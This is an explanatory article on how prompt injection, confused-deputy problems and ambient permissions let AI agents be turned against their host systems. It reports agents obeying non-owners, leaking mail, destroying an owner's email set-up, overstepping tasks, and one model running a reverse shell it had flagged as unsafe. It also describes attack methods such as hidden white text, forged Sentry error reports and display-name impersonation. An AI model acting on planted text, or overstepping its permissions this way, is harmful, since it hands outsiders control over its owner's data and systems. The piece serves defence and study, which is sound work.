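# How trust, permissions and system access let AI agents be turned against the systems they run on

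## How an AI agent can be turned against the system it runs on

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools it can use to act, such as a command shell, a web browser, an email account or a database. A chatbot that goes wrong produces bad text, but an agent that goes wrong can delete a folder or email a private document to a stranger, because someone gave it permission to delete folders and send documents. Most of the security problem arises because the agent acts with real permissions while much of the text that steers it comes from people who don't have those permissions.

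A model only produces text, so software called the harness connects it to its tools. The harness assembles the model's input, finds tool requests in its output, carries them out and returns the results to the model. The damage happens in the agent's host environment, which consists of the machine, accounts, data, settings and memory it runs with.

### One request through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. Before the request reaches the model, the harness builds a prompt around it. The prompt contains general instructions for the model, the list of tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user first, any standing instructions the user keeps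 on file, the name of the current folder, and finally the user's request. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are integers that stand for fragments of text, and generates more tokens one at a time.

In Bolin's example, the model first generates a request to run a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model might then request an edit to the file, which the harness would handle in the same way. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that point.

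The README is now in the prompt, a little below the user's request, so whoever wrote it has contributed to the text from which the model generates its next action. In this case that is probably the user or a colleague, but in another it could as easily be a stranger whose project the user has just downloaded.

Bolin also notes that Codex applies its sandbox, an execution environment that restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, only to its own shell tool. The harness describes this sandbox to the model, but tools that the user adds, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data), have to enforce their own restrictions.

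### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, would abandon a translation task if the passage to translate contained an order to write something else. He then added a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain tricks and that the model should keep translating, but it still followed the order in the passage. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the problem prompt injection and attributed it to developers combining their own instructions and other people's text in one string. That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to promise to overthrow the president.

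Those strangers were using direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while doing a job for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and built the first demonstrations, against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. When Bing Chat's sidebar was open in the Edge browser, text on a web page could steer the model even if the page's author had made it invisible to human readers. The attacker didn't need to access the victim's computer or type anything to the model.

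Besides web pages, Greshake and colleagues described instructions planted in emails, in public code that a programmer imports, and in personal documents that an application searches. All of this is untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that someone without authority over the agent could have written, including nearly every message in an agent's inbox.

They also noticed that an attacker often did not need to spell out the steps, a problem that has since become worse for defenders. Given only a goal, the model would sometimes work out supporting actions itself, such as running extra searches to find evidence for a false claim. Their demonstrations were qualitative and used the models of early 2023, so they show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. Developers have since trained models to resist planted instructions, with partial success.

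### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers had seen a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, a visitor can type a piece of SQL instead of a name, and the database will execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first fixes the structure of the query, with a placeholder for the username, and then supplies the username separately. The database can then treat whatever the visitor typed only as a name.

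Willison drew this parallel when he named the attack, and he hoped for the same fix, with separate slots for instructions and data. OpenAI already offered a GPT-3 variant with both slots, but attackers could still inject instructions through the data slot. Four days after his first post, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he considered the two-slot solution "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current architecture of language models.

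Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a parser can tell code from data in SQL because SQL has a formal grammar, whereas natural language has no grammar that would allow this, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The same sentence, "please forward this to the accounts team", is part of the content when the agent is summarising an email and a command when the owner types it.

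Codex gives every item in a prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should get, but these roles do not enforce a separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) describes such measures as attempts to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it, since the model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats that line as an instruction. He thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect a complete fix, and he considers it quite possible that none will ever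 arrive. His judgement is based on how current models work and may not hold for all future ones, but it is a reason not to grant an agent access today on the assumption that a fix is coming.

Agents need to follow some of the instructions they read, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a difficulty. A model that ignored everything outside the user's first message would be safer but much less useful. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. Tool documentation is useless unless it changes what the agent does, and an agent asked to summarise one entry in a software project's issue tracker may find that it depends on another and sensibly summarise both. They distinguish this from an attack by the provenance of the text that changed the agent's behaviour (who wrote it and what it came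 from) and by how far the behaviour changed.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Security researchers discussing agents now cite a story from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which he called "nearly true". It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it write its statistics file, the staff gave it permission to write any file in its own directory.

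The company's billing records happened to be in that directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, and it did. The compiler overwrote the billing records, which were lost.

Hardy searched for a faulty line of code and did not find one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmer wrote it, and became wrong when the staff later granted the licence for an unrelated purpose. He concluded that the fault was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. A program like this is a confused deputy, which someone who lacks an authority can trick into using its own.

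The parts of the story line up with those of an email agent as follows.

| Hardy's compiler | An agent that reads email |
|---|---|
| The compiler, which works for whoever runs it | The agent, which works for the owner of the mailbox |
| A licence to write any file in its directory | Permission to read all mail and to send messages |
| A user with no right to alter the billing file | A stranger with no right to read the owner's mail |
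| A file name, supplied as the destination for debugging output | A sentence in a message, supplied as material to summarise |
| The operating system confirms that the compiler may write the file | The mail service confirms that the agent may send |
| The billing records are lost | Private mail goes to the stranger |

The fifth row shows why ordinary access checks do not help much. In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), the engineer Nik Kale imagines an agent that a user has asked to summarise a PDF. Hidden text in the document leads it to change a customer's email address to one the attacker controls and then trigger a password reset. Every credential is valid at every step. The checks establish who is making the request but not whether anyone asked for it. This is privilege escalation, an action influenced by a principal (a person, organisation or agent in whose name an action can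 be authorised) who is not permitted to cause it. The customer database does not recognise the PDF's author as a principal.

The analogy is imperfect, and the differences make the agent harder to protect. Hardy's compiler had one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging output, so a programmer knew which authority each write required. Tymshare's engineers could therefore add a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" between authorities, though they soon found that some programs needed more than two hats. A model generates each tool request from the whole prompt, which mixes the owner's text with the stranger's, so there is no line of code where a programmer could select the right authority. This is roughly what David C means when he calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who can get text into the prompt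 can use the agent's tools directly, and to ask whether they could accept the worst result.

### Standing permissions

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which is permission that a program can use at any time, whoever prompted the action. Most permissions people give an agent are ambient. An agent logged in to a mailbox, for example, keeps its access to the mailbox while it reads a hostile message. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies one object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would have held a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have given it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

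In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and every user should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", a rule now known as least privilege. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The agent needs to search mail, read it and write one file, but it doesn't need to send anything. If it cannot send mail, a planted instruction to forward the inbox fails even if the model tries to follow it.

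The principle is hard to apply to agents because their tasks aren't fixed in advance. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions once, but an agent gets its task from a user's request, and the next request may change it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done, then asks for a summary of the same issue. The first task requires permission to write in one comment box, while the second requires no write permission. Someone or something has to work out these permissions from the wording of the requests, and by the second request the prompt may already contain text from outsiders. Wiping the prompt between tasks would be secure, but the agent would lose everything it had learned. Granting a broad permission once is much easier, which partly explains why agents hold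 so many of them.

### What can happen to the host environment

Five kinds of harm matter here.

- Leaked data. The agent sends private information somewhere it should not go, which security engineers call exfiltration. An assistant that can read mail, look up personal records and send messages has everything it needs.
- Destroyed files, whether the agent deletes them or, like the compiler, writes over them.
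- Changed settings. An altered configuration may do nothing visible on the day and still weaken every later session.
- Stolen credentials. Once a password or access key has left the machine, the thief can use it without the agent, and shutting the agent down no longer helps.
- Lasting outside control. Greshake and colleagues described planted instructions that the model copies into its own long-term memory, so that they return in later conversations, and compromised models that fetch fresh orders from the attacker's server.

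Christodorescu and colleagues collected eleven attacks on real products, including some that leaked secrets from Devin, a coding agent, and one that planted persistent spyware-like instructions in ChatGPT's memory.

None of the first three harms requires an attacker. An agent can delete something nobody wanted deleted because it misread a request to tidy up a folder or guessed wrongly at what vague instructions meant. Hardy doesn't make clear whether an attacker was involved in the loss of the billing records in his story. He says that a user supplied the file's name but never says why.

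The distinction matters when someone chooses a safeguard. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that mechanisms built to prevent mistakes are of little value against an attacker who can deliberately bypass them. A reminder in the prompt to be careful with deletions may well stop most careless ones. But an attacker will look for wording that gets past the reminder, and if a check works 99% of the time, he will search for the other 1%. Withholding permission to delete works against both carelessness and attack. So does least privilege generally, which Saltzer and Schroeder justified primarily as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors.

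## Whose text the agent treats as instructions

An agent's owner needs a list of everyone who can get text into its prompt before deciding what it may access. The company that trained the model supplies general rules, and the application's developer adds a system prompt. The user can type requests, and so can the other members of a group chat. Many more people supply text without addressing the agent. They write the emails, documents and web pages it reads, run the tools it calls, or own other agents it works with. For coding agents, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also lists pull requests (proposed changes to a software project), the project's change history, and the instruction files that projects keep for agents.

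How much an agent trusts a piece of text by default depends on the role the harness assigns to it, and tool output ranks below the system, developer and user roles. Members of a chat and other agents have no role of their own, so their messages get the rank of whichever role the harness puts them under, which may well be the user's. Similarly, if the harness loads instruction files automatically, a file that came with a stranger's repository gets the same trust as notes the user wrote.

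### Training the model to rank its sources

Role labels work only if the model follows them, so developers train it to do so. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trace this method to the instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. The original hierarchy ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output, which it classed as untrusted. OpenAI, where Guo and colleagues work, later added a level for developer messages between system and user. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

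Guo and colleagues define the rule as a procedure. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the set of responses that the $i$-th role would accept, starting with the most trusted role. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each role can add restrictions within what the roles above it allow. If no response could satisfy both a role's instruction and those of the roles above it, the model should ignore the lower role's instruction. For example, if the system message requires valid JSON (a structured data format) and the user asks for a poem, the model can write the poem in JSON. If the user also insists on plain text, the model should ignore the plain-text requirement.

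Read literally, the rule allows a planted instruction that doesn't contradict any higher-ranked instruction. A user who asks for a summary of today's mail hasn't told the agent not to forward it. The model has to infer that prohibition from the request unless someone with a higher rank has written it down. An owner who relies on the hierarchy is therefore better off with an explicit rule, for example that the agent never follows instructions in a message to send mail.

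Conflicts between instructions of equal authority also cause problems. When Guo and colleagues set up a second model to monitor the first, they told it that the later of two such instructions takes precedence. That rule is sensible for a single user who changes her mind, but in a group chat where every message has the user's rank, it gives control to whoever spoke last.

Their method trains a model against an attacking model that has no safety guardrails. Each exercise consists of a high-priority instruction, a blank for a lower-priority message, and a short program that grades the reply. The attacking model drafts a message, tries it on the model in training, and revises it based on the result, within a fixed number of tries. The model in training then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the replies that follow the high-priority instruction. Some exercises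 contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. Without these exercises, the model refused too often, and its helpfulness score on safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

Guo and colleagues applied this to GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Its average robustness across 16 sets of tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also paid 127 people to attack the models by hand. Those who succeeded at a challenge shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts against the trained one (an average of 52 per assignment, up from 33). Adding a monitoring model that checked each reply lowered the figure to 7.1%.

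This is real progress, but most of it concerns text replies. The human attackers were trying to make a model break rules about what it says, such as keeping a password secret, and the model had no access to a shell or a mailbox. The evidence on agents is more limited. On OpenAI's internal collection of planted instructions, the score rose from 44% to 100%, but that collection is fixed, and real attackers adapt. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test that also includes malicious instructions in tool output, the score rose only from 88% to 91%. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished one, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

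Other researchers have since found gaps in the scheme itself. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (April 2026) argues that training ties trust to a few fixed role labels, while an agent may read from many kinds of source. For example, an email from the owner's accountant and a web page by an anonymous stranger both reach the agent as tool output. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool output. The model then has ten pairs of levels to distinguish, but the accountant's email and the stranger's web page still both belong to the lowest level.

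The training data also had a gap. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) split a task into goals and constraints and found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no examples of one goal conflicting with another. OpenAI's exercises mostly concern constraints, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret. A planted instruction to drop the user's job and do a different one looks more like a conflict between goals. Chen and colleagues trained two fairly small open models on such conflicts, and both followed the hierarchy significantly better on real-world tasks that weren't in the training data.

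It is still hard to measure how well the ranking holds while an agent is working. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the boundary brittle, citing evaluations from 2024 and 2025 in which proprietary models gave too much weight to the user's request. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that IHEval, an earlier test that does cover tool output, gives the model tool calls and results written in advance. So the model never picks a tool, and nothing it does changes the environment.

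### One malicious request, three routes

Other agents have no fixed place in this ranking. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compared how models respond to the same malicious request when it comes from a user, a document or another agent. The request was to unpack and run an opaque program that would give the attacker remote control of the machine. They tested 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models. The agents ran on a Linux virtual machine with ordinary user rights.

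In the direct test, the attacker typed the request to an agent with terminal access. Seventeen of the 18 models ran the program, including five that had identified the request as malicious.

For the document test, Lupinacci and colleagues hid the request in a file in the agent's knowledge base, as tiny white text on a white background. An innocent user then asked a question that made the agent retrieve the file. Fifteen models ran the program and also answered the user's question correctly, so the user had no sign that anything was wrong.

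The third test used two agents. The first read the poisoned document and talked to the user but had no terminal. It could pass work to the second, which had a terminal and whose only job was to carry out instructions and return the output. All 18 models ran the program in this arrangement.

A model counted as vulnerable if the attack worked even once. Lupinacci and colleagues combined three versions of the command with two accompanying messages and ran each of the six resulting prompts up to three times, giving the attacker up to 18 attempts per route. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of working, a model would have an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable after 18 attempts. The figure of 17 of 18 models therefore counts those an attacker could break with some persistence, and doesn't measure how often a single attempt works.

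The models were still clearly vulnerable, though. In the document test, the most effective of the six prompts worked on 14 of the 18 models (a success rate of 0.778), and with a peer agent the best prompt worked on all of them. Choosing the best prompt afterwards makes the attack look more effective, but a real attacker can also try several prompts and keep the one that works.

Lupinacci and colleagues kept their system prompts minimal, along the lines of "Please complete tasks efficiently and securely", to measure the models' own resistance to attack. Their results therefore apply to models with terminal access and no added safeguards. A commercial product with approval prompts, filters and a sandbox might do better, and so might newer models, since every model in the study is now more than a year old.

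Because every model failed the third test, they conclude that models treat fellow agents as inherently trustworthy. The result is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Fifteen models had already failed both of the other tests, so only three (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4) resisted a person or a document but obeyed a peer. In the third test, the agent with the terminal also had a different job, which was to execute whatever it received, and the command reached it without the manipulative message that might have aroused suspicion. None of the tests had a person give the same bare command to the same execute-only agent, so the study can't show whether the agent obeyed because it trusted a peer or because its job was to execute commands.

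The distinction may not matter much to the owner of such a system, because an agent that runs whatever another agent sends it is exposed to everyone who can write to that other agent.

Lupinacci and colleagues then tested whether narrower tools would help, using GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced the terminal with a tool meant only to check whether a machine at a given network address responds (a ping). The direct and document attacks still worked on all three models, because the models passed the attacker's command to the tool along with the address, and the tool sent its input to the system's command line without checking it. The peer attack failed because the agent with the tool picked out only the address it needed and dropped the rest.

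The peer attack worked again on all three with a file-search tool that could launch other programs. Lupinacci and colleagues call this behaviour "capability implies permission", because the models acted as if having a tool entitled them to use it for anything it could do. A tool can therefore be used for anything its accepted inputs allow, even if its description calls it "ping" or "search". Checking that a ping tool's input is a network address does restrict its use.

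### Owners, non-owners and impostors

The problem of who may give an agent orders persisted with newer models. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents in February 2026 with email accounts, persistent memory, and access to a shell and to Discord, a group chat service. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to break them. Two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All six used OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants.

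Shapira and colleagues define an agent's owner as the person who sets it up and can change or revoke its permissions. Anyone who talks to it without administrative authority is a non-owner. OpenClaw advises that its agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not be able to message them directly. The researchers knowingly ignored this advice and gave the agents unrestricted shell access. Their findings therefore apply to people who connect a personal assistant to a shared channel, which is easy to do, and much less to people who follow OpenClaw's advice.

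#### Obeying the wrong person

The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as the request looked harmless. Both Claude agents listed directories, created and transferred files, and disclosed file contents for a researcher who had no authority from their owner. One of them became suspicious when a non-owner asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner. It refused, but disclosed the owner's private email address in the process.

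Ash, an agent running on Kimi, disclosed emails to someone who was not its owner. He complained about a lost email, claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of recent messages to help find it. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, and when he asked, gave him the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him.

Another Kimi agent guarded a mailbox in which the researchers had planted a social security number, a bank account number and medical details. It refused when a non-owner asked for the social security number, but when he asked for the whole email, it sent everything unredacted.

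Obeying non-owners sometimes destroyed the owner's property. A non-owner told Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting mail. After more pressure, it offered to reset the entire local email set-up, asked her to confirm, and did it. The owner's agent lost access to mail, and he had to rebuild the set-up by hand, while the message remained in the mailbox on the provider's website. Asking for confirmation didn't protect the owner because Ash asked the person making the request, who had no authority to approve it.

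Appeals to guilt also worked. Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them, and one of them objected. He rejected each apology until the agent had deleted names and research descriptions from its memory, promised to leave the server and stopped answering other people, but it refused to delete its whole memory file. Ash put the owner's word above this non-owner's, but only after the owner stepped in and wrote that the server belonged to Ash. It then agreed at once to stay.

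#### Impersonating the owner

A researcher tried to impersonate Ash's owner by changing his Discord display name to match the owner's. In the channel where he had already made suspicious requests, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was different and refused. He then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation there, and took him for the owner because of his name and tone. It followed his instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, change its own name, and give him administrative access.

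The information that would have exposed him was available both times, but Ash compared the IDs in only one channel, as one would expect if the check depends on what happens to be in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions. That would help on Discord, but the model could still fail to compare it with the sender's ID, and other services may not offer permanent IDs.

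A different researcher gained influence over Ash without impersonating anyone. He persuaded it to write a "constitution" for the chat server with him and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The document was on a website where he could edit it, and he later added special days on which the agent had to behave in prescribed ways. Ash refused about half the time, but he reworded the entries until it complied in every case. It removed members from the server and sent emails intended to make another agent shut down. It also passed the link to other agents unprompted, which gave him a possible way to influence them too.

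#### Where the agents refused

The same agents refused many other attacks. One researcher tried to get an agent to spread a fake system announcement containing hidden instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the hidden text, recognised an attempt to steal data, and refused. It also rejected instructions inside an image, false configuration commands and more than 14 variations on made-up authority tags. Ash would not forge the sender of an email however the researcher framed the request. The agent that had leaked the mailbox refused to edit the stored mail directly to change a bank account number, though it had the access to do so.

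Both Claude agents also correctly rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over his Discord account, but their checks were weak. They messaged the Discord account to ask whether it was really him, and an impostor would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further evidence.

Agents could also make other agents more careful. When a non-owner asked both Claude agents to move a file, one refused and the other complied. The agent that refused later read the other's report of its day and warned it that the request was a familiar way of probing their systems. The other agent promised to stop complying, but Shapira and colleagues could not find the new policy in its memory files.

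Most of these results would make sense if the agents judged what a request looked like much more reliably than who was making it. Requests to forge emails or steal data look bad whoever makes them, and the agents mostly refused. Listing someone's recent messages looks like ordinary office work even when the person asking isn't the owner. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, whom it is talking to and what it owes each of them. Without one, they write, agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or coercively.

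The study can't be used to estimate how often any of this happens, because Shapira and colleagues set out to find examples of failure and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They mention that several people had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The worst incidents all involved agents running on Kimi, but this does not show that Claude is safe, because the researchers did not try the same attacks on both models.

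### When a trusted tool carries a stranger's words

The Discord attackers had to talk to the agent. In June 2026 Tenet Security, which sells security for AI agents, described a way to reach coding agents without talking to them, through Sentry, a popular service that collects error reports from software. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) explains that a website has to send Sentry a report when something goes wrong in a visitor's browser, so the key for sending reports is part of the page's public code. Sentry documents this as safe because the key only allows writing, not reading.

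Sentry accepts error reports from anyone who has the public key, which was reasonable while people read the reports. Now a developer may ask a coding agent to fix the open errors, and the agent fetches them through MCP. A stranger who has copied the key can submit a false report whose text looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. The agent can't tell whether the report came from a crash or a stranger, and it follows the false advice with the developer's full privileges. As with Tymshare's compiler, a harmless permission became dangerous later, in this case when someone let a program with more authority read the reports.

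Tenet reports a success rate of 85% across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and says it found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. These are the firm's own figures, and accounts of what it tested differ. Muncaster writes of more than 100 real-world targets. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes assistants at more than 100 companies running Tenet's test code. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) says that over 100 agents acted on false errors "in controlled testing" and separately claims confirmed execution at outside organisations. The 2,388 organisations are those whose keys accept reports from outsiders, but the attack can work only where an agent reads those reports.

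The mechanism doesn't depend on the percentages. According to Muncaster, the agents ran the planted code even when their prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data. Sentry added a content filter after Tenet notified it on 3 June. A filter can catch wording that someone has anticipated, but outsiders can still write to a source that the agent treats as advice.

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes a follow-up that Tenet presented in August. Cloudflare's firewall, which screens traffic to websites, records the requests it blocks word for word. An attacker can therefore put text in the log by sending a request that the firewall will block. When an analyst asks an agent to review the log, the agent may mistake the attacker's text for a genuine finding and act on it. Tenet says this worked nine times out of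 ten against Claude Code with Cloudflare's recommended set-up. It also found more than 2,700 public keys that outsiders could use to plant false alerts in Datadog, a monitoring service.

The August work includes a more recent case of trust between agents. Seer, Sentry's own AI for analysing errors, read a false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then trusted Seer and ran the code. This is one demonstration by a security vendor, and it covered a narrower range of models than Lupinacci and colleagues tested, but it used commercial products and did not need an agent built merely to execute orders. The attacker's text also gained credibility along the way, because it appeared to come from Sentry by the time it reached the coding agent.

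A single product that works in stages can also turn untrusted text into trusted text. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), the security engineer Elad Meged describes attacks on coding agents in three vendors' own repositories, which began with text in an outsider's pull request. In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a workflow could leave information in a shared folder that the next stage treated as trusted context. The harness for Anthropic's agent approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output by default, which leaked secrets. Meged considers neither decision wrong on its own. He attributes the vulnerabilities to the harness's decisions about trust and regards prompt injection as only the way to deliver the attack.

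### Checking who wrote it

A model can't verify authorship from text alone, because a stranger can type any display name, sender line or claim of authority. The harness can check by getting an account's permanent ID from the chat service or comparing a file with the version the owner approved. It also has to keep the authorship information attached when one agent summarises a text for another, particularly in designs that set an action's permissions according to who wrote the text that led to it. Even a verified author may lack authority, so an agent shouldn't send a colleague the owner's mail just because his email asking for it is genuine.

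The checks in the last column come from the cases above and from ordinary security practice. Some sources can't be usefully checked, and the agent's owner should assume that an attacker wrote any text from them.

| Source | Who can write to it | Usual trust | How to verify authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and developer messages | The model's provider and the application's developer | Highest | The harness inserts them itself and keeps all other text out of these roles |
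| The user's requests | Whoever controls the user's session | High | Login, with a fresh check through a separate channel before serious actions |
| A shared chat | Every member, under any display name the service allows | Often the same as the user's | The harness compares the permanent account ID with the owner's, in every channel |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Low in principle | Sender authentication can confirm the sending domain, but not who wrote quoted or forwarded text |
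| Documents and web pages | Their authors and editors, and on some sites any visitor | Low in principle | A signature or reliable edit history, where one exists; otherwise none |
| Instruction files in a project | The owner, or whoever supplied the repository or a change to it | High once the harness loads them | Comparison with a version the owner has reviewed |
| Pull requests and issues | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | Low in principle | Account ID and project role, which the harness fetches separately from the text |
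| Error reports and logs | Anyone who can cause an error, trigger a block or copy a public key | Often that of the tool that stores them | None for reports sent with a public key |
| Other agents | The agent itself and, indirectly, everyone whose text it has read | Often the same as the user's | A signed message identifies the agent; a record of its sources has to travel with the request |
| The agent's own memory | The agent, under the influence of anything it has read | High | The harness records the source of each entry when the agent saves it |

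## What the agent can reach, including its own settings

After identifying who can get text into the prompt, the owner's next step is to list what the agent could do if one of those people took control of it. The names of the connected tools are only a starting point. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, warns that approving a familiar service does not mean approving every action it offers. One connection to a ticketing system may let the agent search tickets, change them, write to outsiders and administer the whole system.

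### Levels of access

An agent can do harm even with read-only tools, which don't let it delete or alter anything. It can leak what it reads through its answer, or through the request it sends to someone else's server when it fetches a web page. If manipulated, it can also give bad advice. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe a proprietary assistant they tested in 2025, which read bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub and recommended fixes. When the error details in a report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report, so anyone who could file a report could influence the recommended fix.

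A single-purpose tool does one job, such as sending an email or paying an invoice, and the inputs it accepts limit the harm it can do. That limit can be loose, as it was for the ping tool that ran an attacker's commands. Even with a tightly limited tool, an agent can do something nobody authorised. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which is outside its task.

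Some developers try to make a command line nearly as safe as a single-purpose tool by restricting it to a list of approved commands. The GitHub assistant's developers did this with its terminal. They started with commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, left out those they considered dangerous, and banned risky options for some of the rest. But two of the permitted commands, both everyday utilities for finding and editing files, have lesser-known features that start other programs. Eykholt and colleagues could use these features to run whatever they liked, starting from only a bug report.

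They found that the container (the isolated environment the assistant ran in) could connect freely to outside machines and reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories that used the assistant. The company's monitoring did not flag any of this, because the activity came from a trusted internal service. An owner should treat a terminal restricted to a list of permitted commands as a full shell until someone has checked that none of those commands can start another program.

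With an ordinary shell, an agent can do anything the user's account can do. Without administrator rights, it can read saved access keys, delete all the user's documents, install software and use any service the user is logged in to. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers traced such installations to the programs that started them, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, says that agents treat vendors' documentation as "ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

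Chandran and Kavitha, writing for the security company CyberProof, describe a live incident in which a legitimate, digitally signed coding agent delivered and ran a credential-theft attack. The signature confirmed only who made the agent, not whose instructions it was following.

The model's own caution is a weak limit on what an agent can reach. The second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested was a platform on which customers build agents. When the researchers asked for code that would give an outside machine control of a shell, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The platform also had a debugging interface that ran users' code without involving the model, so a more cautious model would not have stopped code run that way.

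Administrator rights extend the agent's access to whatever the operating system withholds from ordinary users, such as other people's accounts, system files and security software. Users sometimes grant these rights for convenience by letting the agent run commands as administrator through `sudo` without a password. The agent can then install system updates unattended. Eykholt and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the agent's session can use the same permission to change users' passwords and keep control of the machine.

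Write access to the agent's own settings, code or memory doesn't fit neatly above or below these levels. An agent that can only edit files in one folder can still change its own settings if its settings file is in that folder.

### Reachable surface, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI's guide offers three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface covers which data and systems the agent can access, what it can do with them, and where it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with security controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can cause before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

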